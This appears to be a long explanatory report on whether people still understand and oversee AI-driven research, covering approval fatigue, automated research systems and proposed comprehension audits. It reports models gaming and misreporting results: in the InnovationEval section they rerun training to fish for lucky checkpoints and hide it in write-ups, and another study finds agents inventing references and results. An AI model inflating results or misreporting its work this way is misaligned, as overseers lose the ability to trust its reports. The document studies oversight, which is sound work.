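| Use of the assistant | People | Average minutes | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrote the code, then they asked about it | 2 | 24 | 86% |
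| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| AI wrote everything | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Began with questions, ended by delegating | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Repeatedly asked AI to debug or check their code | 4 | 31 | 24% |

The people in the last row sent between five and fifteen requests each and took the longest, yet they understood the least. They would look like the most involved overseers in the companies' counts of how often people step in. At the other extreme, the two people who spent a few minutes asking the assistant how the finished code worked otherwise did almost the same thing as those who delegated everything. These groups are tiny and people chose their own approach, so the differences may reflect the people rather than the approach. But they suggest that people can let AI write code and still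 understand it if they take the time.

The experiment tested whether people learned something new, with a quiz straight after the task. It didn't measure whether anyone forgot what they already knew, so it doesn't establish that experienced researchers are losing their skills. The assistant was a chatbot built on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model far weaker than today's agents. Shen and Tamkin expect the loss to be greater with agents, because a developer using a chatbot at least has to think about the problem to compose a question.

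In two pilot studies, 25 to 35% of the participants told to work without AI used it anyway, and a stricter warning didn't stop them. The researchers had to change recruitment platforms and record participants' screens. A company that wanted its staff to practise without AI, so that they could still judge an agent's work, might have to do something similar.

### Approving agents all day

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies this research to AI agents and concludes that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent's user is trying to get their own work done while judging each step, anticipating harm and keeping track of a plan that changes as the agent runs. The agent interrupts them with requests for permission, most of them harmless. After enough of these requests, people approve without paying close attention, which is called approval fatigue.

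People cope by taking shortcuts. According to research that Mitchell and colleagues cite, experienced developers tend to assume that an agent will do what its plan describes, and that code is correct if it passes its tests. People adopt these assumptions because they hold most of the time. But when an agent departs from its plan or the tests check the wrong thing, a reviewer who relies on these assumptions won't notice.

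Training could make this worse. Suppose a developer improves an agent by rewarding it when users approve its work. Tired users approve confident summaries and simple plans that they can skim, so training would produce more of those, and the next version's users would have even less reason to look closely. This happens, even if nobody intends it, whenever approval is easier to get without careful review than with it. Mitchell and colleagues present this feedback loop as a possibility and don't show it operating in any system.

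The paper also answers the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. It replies that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, whereas an agent acts and asks the user to authorise its actions, often across many steps at once. This explains why adapting would be harder, but doesn't show that people can't do it. The developers who questioned the assistant about its code had in a sense already adapted. Another proposed remedy is better explanations from the agent. The paper's doubts about this have more support, because an explanation helps only someone who reads it critically, and the students in Skitka's experiment ignored a plain instruction to verify.

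However, the evidence is not strong enough to show that oversight degrades the overseer. Much of it comes from people using AI for essays or programming, or from their own reports of losing focus. It doesn't separate the effect of overseeing an agent from the effect of no longer doing the work. If the main cause is lack of practice, a reviewer could keep the skill by writing code one day a week and still approve agents' work on the other four.

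Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for review times that fall while the approval rate stays constant, or that don't rise when changes become more complex. The open-source figures count comments rather than time, but they resemble the second pattern, since changes grew by 65% or more while reviewers wrote fewer comments on each. Recording review times would be a more direct test, but Mitchell and colleagues warn that it is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people who know about the measure may satisfy it without reading more carefully.

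### When AI reviews the code instead

Fewer human comments might be harmless if something else now finds the mistakes. Many projects use AI reviewers, whose comments Bodkin and colleagues excluded from the human count. If an AI reviewer has already pointed out a missing test, a person doesn't need to repeat it, so some of the fall in human comments could reflect a sensible division of labour.

Automated review catches faults that people miss. Anthropic's Claude reviewer, for example, would have caught a third of past claude.ai bugs. Many of the company's staff also thought in 2026 that Claude's code, which had been worse than human code in late 2025, had become about as good. If they are right, reviewers have somewhat fewer faults to find in each thousand lines than they did a year ago.

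This benefit would disappear if people's attention fell far enough. Suppose a project's code contains 100 bugs and attentive reviewers find 60, so 40 get through. If an AI reviewer catches a third of the bugs people miss, only about 27 get through. Now suppose the reviewers relax because the AI has already looked, and find only 40. They miss 60, the AI catches 20 of those, and 40 get through, the same number as without the AI. In this example, the project would be worse off only if people found over a third fewer bugs than before.

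The real margin could be wider, since an AI reviewer may be best at catching the simple bugs that a tired person overlooks. It could also be narrower if the AI reviewer shares the blind spots of the AI that wrote the code. Anthropic tested its reviewer on past incidents, and people wrote at least some of that code.

The calculation also treats all mistakes as bugs, but the code for a flawed experiment can run without errors. In the filter experiment, for example, the two models might train for different lengths of time. An AI reviewer might well catch that if the plan called for equal training, but if the plan never mentioned training length, the code would match what the researcher had approved, and the reviewer would have much less reason to object.

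## Research runs in which people only set the task and accept the result

At Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, people and agents work on the same tasks, so it is hard to tell what the people add. Other groups have given AI a whole research project and not intervened until the end. The missing human steps were probably a formality if the result is good, but they mattered if it is bad in a way that a competent person would have noticed. In each run, somebody or something still had to choose the question, set the measure of success, decide which outputs to keep and check the result.

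### The AI Scientist and its three workshop papers

*Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu et al., 2026) describes The AI Scientist, a system that takes a machine-learning project from idea to finished paper. It proposes ideas, searches the literature, and discards any idea that looks too much like existing work. It then writes and runs code for several versions of an experiment in parallel, and tries to repair the versions that crash. A language model picks the best version to develop further. The system tunes that version, runs the main experiments, and then removes components to see what each contributes. It writes up its notes as a conference paper, and an automated reviewer scores the paper.

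The team sent three of these papers to a workshop at ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, with the organisers' consent. Reviewers knew that some of the 43 papers came from AI but not which ones. They scored one of the team's papers 6, 7 and 6, above the average acceptance threshold, while the other two fell short. The organisers said they would very probably have accepted the higher-scoring paper, but the team withdrew it, having decided in advance to withdraw every AI paper.

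One acceptance out of three papers is weaker evidence of research ability than it sounds, because the workshop accepted 70% of submissions. If each paper had a 70% chance, the chance of at least one acceptance would be 97% (1 − 0.3³), and on average about two would be accepted. Lu and colleagues judged that none of the three met the standard of the main conference. *AI researchers are coming* (Sachs, 2026) quotes Jakob Macke, a professor of machine learning, as saying that not all scientists would regard the accepted paper as properly peer-reviewed.

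People made many of the choices around the papers, though nobody edited the papers themselves. Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* explains that the team picked this workshop for its broad scope. The team gave the system the workshop's theme, and for one paper the team steered it towards practical subjects such as agriculture and chose real-world datasets by hand. People also filtered the outputs at every stage. For the accepted paper, they kept one of 25 ideas, one of eight attempts at the experiment, and one of 24 write-ups.

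Lu and colleagues argue that the filtering only saved money, since the system would have produced the same paper anyway, along with others. That is true of what the system can write, but a company that wanted to do without people would still have to find the good paper among the rest. Some of the filtering was clerical, such as looking for missing citations and duplicated figures, and a script could do most of that. Deciding whether the code tested the stated idea takes more understanding. The automated reviewer was too lenient to take over the selection. It accepted 52% of the 2025 papers that a conference had rejected. In an earlier experiment at another conference, a second human committee accepted only 17% of the papers that the first had rejected.

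A later system got further with more human help. *The Agentic Scientist* (2026) reports that an artificial life conference accepted a paper for a talk at its main event after researchers had thoroughly verified the AI's work and edited the manuscript. The researchers call the system a tool and take responsibility for the paper's claims. The two cases don't show how much the checking and editing helped, because the systems, topics and conferences all differed.

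### Loops that keep whatever improves a score

In Autoresearch, which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released in 2026, an agent edits the code that trains a small language model, runs it, and measures the result on data the model hasn't trained on. If the score improves, the agent keeps the edit and builds on it. Otherwise it tries something else. Autoresearch doesn't automate coming up with research ideas or writing the paper. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a minimal demonstration that automates only the coding and the experiments.

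A person who approved each edit in this loop would add almost nothing, because the loop already keeps or rejects edits by their score. People make the important decisions before the loop starts, when they choose the code, the data and the score, and decide how to deal with luck. Training the same model twice gives slightly different scores, so an agent that tries enough useless edits will find one that seems to help. Suppose the score varies by chance with a standard deviation of 0.2 points. The best of 100 useless edits will then score about 0.5 points above the average, since the highest of 100 draws from a bell curve lies about 2.5 standard deviations up. Running the winning code a few more times would show that the gain was luck, but the agent will do this only if somebody has told it to.

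The score also doesn't show why an edit works. AI Engineer's *autoresearch and automated experimentation* distinguishes optimisation, which finds a better version of something, from finding a repeatable pattern or explaining it. A lab could run such a loop for a month and get much better training code that none of its researchers understands.

Anthropic's automated weak-to-strong study (2026) has a similar structure but a harder problem. In weak-to-strong training, a weaker model supervises the training of a stronger one. Researchers use this as a stand-in for people supervising AI more capable than themselves. Several agents worked in parallel to improve the training, and an automatic test measured how well the stronger model performed. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) notes that Anthropic reported an improvement over a limited human comparison.

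People chose both the problem and the metric, which was a large part of the research. They had to decide that one model teaching another can reveal something about people supervising AI. If that is wrong, the agents can keep raising the score without improving supervision, and nothing in their experiments will show it. After people had made those choices, approving the agents' individual experiments would have been mostly a formality.

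### InnovationEval: inventing a method people had already found

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports the first results of InnovationEval, Epoch AI's test of whether AI can invent a training method as good as one people recently published. The human method, called SDPO, has a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. Owen and Bye gave Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol a strong existing method to beat and 3,000 hours of GPU time each, but no internet access. People chose the problem and how to measure success, while the models had to come up with ideas, implement them, interpret the results and decide what to submit.

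Neither Sol nor Fable 5 came close to matching the improvement that SDPO brings. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Sol's achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement on a generous reading, but it also made training much slower. After Owen and Bye adjusted for the slowdown and excluded gains that broke the spirit of the task, the figure fell to 15%, and even that seems to have come from copying methods Sol already had access to.

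Both models reported better results than their methods justified. They reran almost identical training runs and benefited from the lucky ones, as in the example of the 100 useless edits, but their transcripts show that they did so deliberately. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved copies of the model that happened to score well. Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Even a researcher who read these write-ups carefully before approving them would have accepted a useless method as an advance. Owen and Bye found the problem because they checked the work behind the write-ups.

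Newer models had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, but they still didn't match its results. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by rebuilding part of SDPO without mentioning where the idea came from. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several bad results. So having a person supply the idea would not have been enough to make these runs succeed.

InnovationEval has covered only one invention so far, and its result for Fable 5 may understate what Anthropic's own staff can get from AI, because, as Kirgis and colleagues point out, Anthropic deliberately limited that model's abilities in frontier AI R&D. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* summarises a more recent test, from November 2026, in which Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models did tasks from Epoch AI's everyday work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee.

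### Researchers grade AI papers on their own questions

Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on research in which no single score defines success. They took questions from two unpublished papers submitted to the NeurIPS 2026 conference, gave them to agents running Claude Opus 4.8, and asked original authors to grade the results. They call this a shadow evaluation. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them, and the other was about detecting changes in the data a model receives. Each agent had six days and $3,000 for its own use of the model, plus computing power for experiments.

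The graders rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They were impressed by the literature reviews and thought the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early ideas. The agents also ran hundreds of experiments and solved nearly all their technical problems without help, but their judgement was much worse. The agent working on personas settled on one approach after five of its planned 42 hours of exploration. The other tried a few signals for detecting changed data and, when they failed, argued that no such signal could work, which one grader called "a huge leap".

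AI reviewers had pointed out many of the same faults during the runs. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but never started again with a different approach. Both stopped with more than half of their model budget unspent. More feedback probably would not have saved these papers, therefore, unless somebody had made the agents act on it.

People intervened three times, to repair a software fault, extend the deadline by a day, and ask for clearer writing. None of this changed the direction of the research, although a count like OpenAI's could include all three interventions. A supervisor might have made more difference by asking the agent at hour five why it had dropped its other ideas, but nobody tested that.

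Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written them and had already answered the same questions themselves. Kirgis and colleagues also acknowledge that some of their core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. When they repeated the second task with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, most of the same failures appeared. This time the agent spent its whole model budget in just over two days, mostly on trying hypotheses, leaving little for testing its best one properly.

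In that run, Sol reported its negative finding honestly, whereas in InnovationEval it had inflated its results, possibly because it had a number to beat. If so, a clear measure of success makes an agent's work easier to score but also gives the agent more reason to game the measure, so the person who sets it may have to check the work more closely. One run of each kind is not enough to confirm this.

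*Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?* (2026) covers many more papers in less depth. It gave agents context from 152 papers that ICLR selected for talks, and compared the agents' choices with those of the human authors. The agents often did not reach the authors' key decisions. This is weaker evidence of bad judgement than an expert's rejection, since a different decision can be just as good.

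### Papers that look better than the files behind them

Zhang and colleagues had three agents each write three complete papers in each of 13 areas of computer science, 117 in total. People supplied only the area and short general guidelines. An AI reviewer that read only the finished papers gave those from Claude Code an average of 5.45 out of 10, compared with 5.59 for human papers that ICLR had accepted and 5.34 for those it had rejected.

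These scores mostly show that the reviewer could tell little from a finished paper. Its scores for accepted and rejected human papers differed by only 0.25 points, while human reviewers' scores for the same papers differed by 1.52. When AI reviewers could also see the code and logs, the average score for each of the three agents fell by 0.4 to 0.9 points. Two of the researchers then inspected every paper and its files. They concluded that none was good enough for a leading conference and sorted the main faults into three types, grouping invented references with fabricated results.

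| Agent (model) | Paper doesn't match code or results | Invented or wrong references | Too little evidence | Experiments depart from the plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | 31% | 36% | 26% | 18% |
| Codex (GPT-5.4) | 5% | 8% | 41% | 21% |
| Kimi Code (K2.5) | 77% | 72% | 82% | 33% |

An approver who reads only the paper can notice thin evidence, such as an experiment on one small dataset, because the paper reports it, but has almost no chance of noticing that a number in the paper differs from the one in the results file. A program could compare many of these numbers, so this part of the check doesn't necessarily need a person. Deciding how much evidence is enough is harder to automate. Codex had few mismatches but often ran small pilot studies, and giving it eight far more powerful GPUs didn't improve its scores.

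The models in this study date from early 2026, and the rates for current models may well be lower. InnovationEval found misleading write-ups from newer models too, but these misled mostly by omission.

The table below shows who did each job in the runs described so far.

| Run | Chose the question | Set the measure | Chose which outputs to keep | Checked the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist | AI, within a theme from people | AI | People | People, then blind reviewers |
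| Autoresearch | A person | A person | The score | The score |
| Weak-to-strong study | People | People | The score | An automatic test |
| InnovationEval | People | People | AI | People |
| Shadow evaluations | The original authors | AI | AI | The original authors |
| Zhang and colleagues' 117 papers | AI, within an area from people | AI | AI | AI reviewers, then people |

Working on its own, AI did best in the two loops, where people had supplied a measure that a program could apply quickly and often. The models failed on InnovationEval even though it also had such a measure, so a good measure isn't enough. It may be much easier to improve existing code step by step than to invent a method.

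### Whether human gates made economics papers more reliable

None of these runs was compared with a version in which people did more. *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (Zhu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) makes that comparison for economics and health research. In one version of the system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did everything from choosing a question to drafting the paper. In the other, a person had to choose the research question, approve the method for separating cause from coincidence before seeing the final estimates, and decide whether to publish.

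Each version ran 100 times across four datasets. Three experts found critical failures, such as impossible questions, invented references, or conclusions that the analysis didn't support, in 72% of runs without the gates and 16% of runs with them. The gap was largest for population registers from Qing-dynasty China, the least familiar dataset, where the failure rate was 88% without the gates and 16% with them.

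This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the human gates, because the version with gates also restricted the language model to reasoning and used fixed code instead of AI-written code to prepare the data and calculate the results. Zhu and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment of 80 runs on two of the datasets, switching the gates and the fixed code on and off separately. The table gives the failure rate over the 20 runs of each combination.

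| | Human gates | No human gates |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed code | 20% | 35% |
| AI-written code | 45% | 70% |

The gates lowered the failure rate by 15 points when the code was fixed and by 25 points when AI wrote it. They therefore account for 30% to 50% of the total 50-point drop, depending on which change is counted first, but this estimate is very uncertain. Across both rows, 13 of 40 runs failed with gates and 21 of 40 failed without them, a difference of 20 points (95% confidence interval about −1 to 41). The gates probably helped, but the smaller experiment's results are also consistent with no effect.

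A larger problem is how Zhu and colleagues counted failures. When a person at the last gate refused to publish a flawed paper, the run counted as a success, because the gate had contained the flaw. By this rule, a person who refused every paper would have a failure rate of zero. In the main results, experts judged the causal argument inadequate in 35 of the 100 runs with gates, but only 16 runs counted as failures. At least 19 runs with an inadequate argument were therefore not counted as failures, presumably because somebody had refused to publish the paper. Counting them would raise the failure rate with gates from 16% to at least 35%, which is roughly half the rate without gates rather than less than a quarter.

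Stopping bad papers is a benefit, and Zhu and colleagues are open about the rule. But the benefit comes partly from not publishing, and measuring how much good work was lost would require counting the sound papers that people refused.

In one of the cases, the system compared rural people with city dwellers to find out whether a health insurance scheme in rural China had reduced inflammation. This comparison only works if the two groups were changing in similar ways before the scheme began, and a test in the fixed code showed clearly that they weren't. Early AI drafts played the problem down, later reviews treated it as serious, and the person at the last gate refused to publish. The refusal was correct, but an automatic rule against publishing after a failed test would also have stopped the paper.

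The smaller experiment comes close to a removal test, since the system without gates moved straight on to the next step. However, that system also lacked the AI agents that prepare the decisions at the gates, so some of the difference may be due to them. Zhu and colleagues also didn't measure how long people spent at each gate or what they looked at, so the gates could have worked because people thought hard about each decision, or because the system had to settle its method before it saw the results.

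*An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026), which covers 324 studies that agents ran, has a better record of what people did. The researchers left notes in the logs of 99 runs. In 91 runs a stage was stopped and restarted, in 73 of them because of usage limits, crashes, ended sessions, or pauses to spread out the use of AI. In at most ten runs, the researchers made decisions that the agents' rules didn't cover. They gave five runs an extra round of checks, settled two unresolved checks themselves, and decided where to find the main estimate in three runs.

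People took part in about 31% of these studies if every note counts as an intervention, or about 3% if only decisions outside the rules count. The lower figure is probably closer to how often the agents needed human judgement during a run, but people had also written the rules. The rules weren't perfect, since in two runs an automatic check passed an incomplete set of analyses, and the researchers had to discard that stage.

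### OpenAI's 722 mathematics manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to, or progress on, 372 mathematics problems. Retraction Watch, a site that tracks withdrawn research, reported that OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. Mowshowitz writes in *New Math from OpenAI* that the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. People therefore chose the problems but contributed very little while the model worked on most of them.

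They hardly had to set a measure of success either, because a proof is valid or it isn't. According to the Xena Project, which promotes computer-checked mathematics, about 45% of the papers came with code for Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof. A person's approval of the logic in these roughly 325 papers would be a formality. Somebody still has to confirm that the statement in the code is the one mathematicians wanted to prove, but that takes much less time than following the proof.

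Someone still needs to read the other 400 or so papers, which would take one mathematician more than a year and a half at one paper a day. OpenAI may have had many of them checked before posting them, but it accepted at least three too early. Those three withdrawals are only 0.4% of the 722 papers, but that figure is weak evidence of the true error rate because nobody could have read more than a few of the papers closely in one day.

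Accepting work first and checking it later is less risky in mathematics than in AI research. Anyone with the right training can examine a published proof, and whoever published it can quickly withdraw it. A company that accepts a wrong conclusion about training data before checking it may already have trained a model on that data by the time anyone finds the mistake.

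## Proposals that make people show they understand the work

A company could test whether its researchers understand the work they approve by questioning them without letting AI answer for them. In October 2026, Bodkin and colleagues proposed comprehension audits, in which independent experts orally examine the people responsible for a piece of research. If those people can't explain the research, the company pauses any release that depends on it. As far as Bodkin and colleagues know, no earlier published scheme for checking AI companies required this.

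Regulators already examine nuclear reactor operators and pilots before licensing them. But engineers understand reactors and aircraft much better than anyone understands large AI models, so examiners of AI researchers first have to decide how much understanding they can fairly expect.

### The least a person has to understand

Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call this minimum the Cognitive Integrity Threshold. Below it, a person may still approve AI work but can no longer oversee it. Staying above it takes three abilities, and being good at one doesn't make up for lacking another. Verification is finding errors in an output that sounds right. Reconstruction is rebuilding the reasoning behind the output under time pressure, without an AI summary. Boundary awareness is noticing when the evidence is too weak to justify continuing, and stopping.

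In the filter experiment, verification would mean noticing that the two models had trained for different lengths of time. Reconstruction would mean explaining why a comparison of these models can be used to judge the filter. A researcher with boundary awareness would see that one pair of small models is not enough to decide what goes into a large training run.

The threshold doesn't require people to do the work by hand. Programmers can forget a language's syntax as long as they know what the code assumes and how it can fail. Crossing the threshold also differs from automation bias, which concerns how people behave when they make a decision. One researcher may accept a result too quickly but still be able to work out later what went wrong, while another may check everything diligently but slowly lose the knowledge that makes checking useful. To tell these cases apart, Lin and colleagues suggest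 testing people without AI, for example by planting a bug and asking a programmer to diagnose it.

Lin and colleagues expect oversight to collapse suddenly, because AI hides gaps in people's knowledge until something unusual happens. This fits the experience of the Anthropic employee who realised they had lost track of their work only when everything broke. But a gradual decline would fit that experience too, and Lin and colleagues have no measurements showing a sharp threshold. They also leave each field to decide what people must know, who should test them, and what happens if they fail. Bodkin and colleagues specify these details for AI companies.

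### From choosing the work to pausing it

A comprehension audit covers one contribution, a unit of research that changes what a company builds or believes. A new dataset or an experiment with its conclusion would count, even if the experiment took hundreds of agent runs. Whoever directed the work and accepted the results must answer for all of it, including anything AI did alone.

The auditors are technical experts who spend months inside the company, with access to its code and documents. They follow upcoming releases and large allocations of computing power, and look for signs of falling attention, such as fewer review comments per line of code. They choose some contributions at random and others because they are important or look neglected. They then study the code, results and records of decisions without telling the team. They can drop a contribution they didn't pick at random if the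 risk looks low or the evidence of understanding is good, but they have to explain why in writing.

The team hears about the audit only when the auditors are ready to meet. The notice should be too short for people to learn what they didn't know, though Bodkin and colleagues don't specify a number of days. The company chooses who attends, and the auditors can call in anyone else who played a substantial part. If the meeting doesn't happen in time, the contribution goes on hold until it does.

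The meeting resembles a thesis defence and might last up to 90 minutes. Participants may use AI to find and display their work, but not to analyse it or produce answers. They must also say when an answer depends on something they learned afterwards, because the audit tests what they understood when they did the work. Nobody has to know everything, but at least one person must be able to answer questions about each important aspect. The required depth varies, and the table gives examples from the filter experiment.

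| Depth required | What it applies to | A possible question |
|---|---|---|
| Deep understanding | Design, how the code behaves, how the research proceeded | Why did you compare these two models? |
| Familiarity | Key findings, analysis of the results | Did any of the runs look odd? |
| Limited | What happens inside the model | Why does filtered text improve its reasoning? |

These depths suit software better than research. People seem to add the most when they decide whether to trust a result, yet the audit requires only familiarity with results. A stricter standard would be unfair if it required researchers to explain why a model behaves as it does, because often nobody can. But they can find out whether the filter favours text that resembles the test problems, and a company should want a thorough answer to that question.

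The auditors then give one of three grades. A team passes if its understanding is adequate everywhere the auditors looked. It passes conditionally, with a deadline for improvement, if a gap is in a less important part or arose because a key person left. It fails if there is even one critical gap. The company must then pause every release that depends on the contribution, including for internal use, until the team shows it has caught up. If a unit keeps failing, it loses permission to release anything and has to withdraw the affected releases. Teams can appeal to a review board, but the restrictions stay in force during the appeal.

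### A fictional team that fails

Bodkin and colleagues illustrate the grading with two fictional audits, which Claude drafted and they edited. In one, a team of five has built a program that tries many settings for fine-tuning (further training of an existing model). The program scores each resulting model and automatically sends the best one to other teams. Agents wrote about 70% of the code, the tests passed, and somebody reviewed every change.

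The team's leader explains the design well, including why the program combines accuracy, a set of regression tests and a safety check into one score. An auditor then asks what happens to a run that stops early. The leader says the program leaves it out. A colleague checks the code and finds that it fills in the missing measurements with the median of the completed runs, and nobody in the room knows whether the program has already ranked such a run first.

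The missing measurement could be the safety check. Suppose three completed runs score 60, 70 and 90 on it. A run that crashed before the check would receive the median, 70, and if its accuracy was high enough, the program could send other teams a model whose safety nobody had tested. The team fails despite its good answers about the design. It has to find out whether the program has already sent out such a model, correct the scoring and show that it now understands the code.

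The case is invented, so it can't show that real auditors would ask the right follow-up question. Its details also don't quite fit Bodkin and colleagues' claim that every process metric looked healthy while the gap developed, because the auditors chose this team after its output had tripled and its review comments per line had fallen.

The other fictional team passes, although its work has a serious weakness. An engineer got a strange benchmark result, reran the test, and discarded the first result without being able to justify doing so. The engineer can explain what they did and sees the problem when an auditor raises it, so the auditors only recommend more rigour. This kind of audit can therefore pass a team whose conclusion is wrong. That gives people less reason to hide mistakes, but the company still needs another way to check its conclusions.

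### How many audits it takes

Nobody could examine every contribution this way, so the audits rely on sampling. If a share *f* of contributions would fail, the chance that *n* chosen at random all pass is (1 − *f*)^*n*, and the chance of finding at least one failure is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*. For that chance to be at least *p*, the sample size *n* must be at least ln(1 − *p*)/ln(1 − *f*), rounded up to a whole number.

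With a failure rate of 25% and a 99% chance of detection, the formula gives slightly more than 16, so the company needs 17 audits. With a failure rate of 10% and a 90% chance of detection, it gives 21.9, so the company needs 22. The table repeats the figures from Bodkin and colleagues and adds a row for a failure rate of 1%.

| Share of contributions that would fail | 50% chance of finding one | 90% chance | 99% chance |
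|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 1% | 69 | 230 | 459 |

Seventeen audits a quarter would almost certainly reveal that a company's staff had broadly stopped understanding their work. If staff had lost track of only one contribution in a hundred, the same audits would have about a 16% chance of finding such a contribution. Auditors looking for rare gaps therefore have to use warning signs to choose what to audit, rather than choosing at random.

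The formula also assumes that auditors recognise every failure. If they missed half, a true failure rate of 25% would look like 12.5%, and a company would need 35 audits instead of 17. Finding one failure in 17 audits is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.1% to 29% (95% confidence interval), so a small sample is more useful for detecting failures than for estimating how common they are.

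### What a pilot would cost

No company had tried these audits when the paper appeared. Bodkin and colleagues propose a pilot of 22 audits, with two outside auditors working full time for about three months, or about 1,000 hours in total. Each audit would include a 90-minute meeting with four staff, which adds up to 132 hours of staff time across the pilot. Reading reports and responding to findings would bring this to about 150 hours, or roughly seven per audit, not counting the work of giving the auditors access. A failed audit during the pilot would not require the company to stop anything.

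This estimate leaves out the time people would need to understand their work well enough to pass, which is probably the largest part of the total. If 500 researchers each spent an extra hour a day reading their agents' output, they would spend 30,000 hours over 60 working days, or 200 times the estimate for the pilot. The purpose of the audits is to get people to do this extra reading, but a company deciding whether to adopt them would have to count the time it takes.

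Bodkin and colleagues want the two auditors to grade separately and agree at least 90% of the time. High agreement would show that the grading is consistent, but two auditors could both mistake fluent talk for understanding. Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that if the pilot found no gaps, it could mean either that the staff understand their work or that the audit can't detect that they don't.

A company could learn more by secretly including in the test a few people who had never worked on the contribution. It could give them the usual notice and let them study with AI. If they passed, the company would know that the notice was too long or the questions were too easy.

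### Cramming for the exam

Such a trial would also help answer the most obvious objection, that people will approve work unread and study it only once they hear about the audit. AI makes this easier, since an agent that wrote the code can also explain it and rehearse likely questions with them. To counter this, Bodkin and colleagues rely on short notice, follow-up questions, and records from the time of the work. A team that studies late will at least understand its work by the end and may find a flaw before release, but that could be too late for a dataset that has already gone into a large training run.

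STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has adopted a requirement that is much easier to prepare for. Every submission to the 2027 conference needs a video in which an author explains the paper. Papers were due on November 2, 2026, and videos two weeks later. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* describes a concern that authors can now use AI to solve important open problems without understanding them, and then can't answer basic questions when they present the work.

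STOC's *Author Video Instructions* call for a 20- to 30-minute video in which at least one listed author is visible. Authors can use AI to make the slides but not to give the talk. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk alone. This could hurt a nervous speaker who understands the work. Auditors in the other proposal are supposed to make allowances for anxiety, disability and language.

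Viewers can't ask a video follow-up questions, such as what happens when a run stops early. With two weeks to prepare, an author could learn to explain the main ideas clearly and still be unable to answer the first such question. But the rule covers every paper, whereas audits cover only a sample. STOC lists 1,665 submissions, about twice as many as in each of the previous two years. At 25 minutes each, the videos would run for almost 700 hours, or seven hours for each of the 99 members of the programme committee. Adding even a short live examination would take far more of their time.

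A conference can also accept a weaker test than an AI company can, because a correct proof remains correct even if its author doesn't understand it.

### Who hires the auditors

Auditors may be lenient with a company that pays them or can refuse to invite them back. METR took no payment from Anthropic but acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access. Bodkin and colleagues propose rotating auditors and having a separate board oversee them. Ideally, a law would also require outside audits and stop companies from choosing their auditor. Bodkin and colleagues concede that few organisations have the expertise to do these audits and that most depend on companies' voluntary cooperation.

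Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to letting independent evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Neither commitment includes testing what staff understand, according to Bodkin and colleagues, but the evaluators would already have much of the access they need to do that testing.

Both companies also hold certificates under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. Bodkin and colleagues point out that auditors for that standard check whether management processes exist, not whether staff understand the work. Auditors might therefore confirm that a person approves every experiment even at a company where nobody reads the results.

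### Competition and blame

A company that pauses a release after a failed audit may fall behind a rival that does no audits. Bodkin and colleagues answer that companies also have a commercial interest in understanding their own systems, and that a legal mandate would bind every company. The commercial interest exists but is probably too weak during a race, because the benefit is uncertain and the delay is immediate. Their design also makes the company's own engineering and research leaders responsible for enforcing the pause, while auditors only monitor compliance. Without a mandate, the people under the most pressure to release would decide whether to pause.

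Audits could also turn researchers into scapegoats. A manager might demand eight times the output and then blame the researcher who couldn't keep up with the reading. Under the proposal, failing an audit can't lead to discipline or a worse performance review, the team is responsible as a group, and a senior executive has to fix the problem. However, colleagues in a team of five will still know who couldn't answer.

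Lin and colleagues argue that responsibility should match a person's ability to check the work and intervene, so an organisation that makes understanding impossible should be responsible itself. It can change how staff use AI, add a second reviewer, limit the role, or hand oversight to somebody able to do it. Bodkin and colleagues' rule that an executive must fix a failure is consistent with this, provided the executive may reduce the workload and doesn't simply tell the team to study harder.

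Some researchers doubt that people need to understand the work if AI can check it better. Lin and colleagues reply that a more reliable system gives people less practice at handling the rare failures they are needed for. Bodkin and colleagues would accept AI review in place of human understanding only if someone made a strong case that it is safe, which they say nobody has yet done. Neither argument shows that a person who understands the work will catch what an AI reviewer misses.

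### Understanding a choice without having made it

A researcher could let an agent choose the question, the method and the conclusion, then study everything until they could defend it. They would pass an audit honestly, yet have contributed nothing. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (October 2026) suggests that something similar happens without any plan to deceive. In this trial, 50 professional analysts carried out a realistic statistical analysis with Claude Code.

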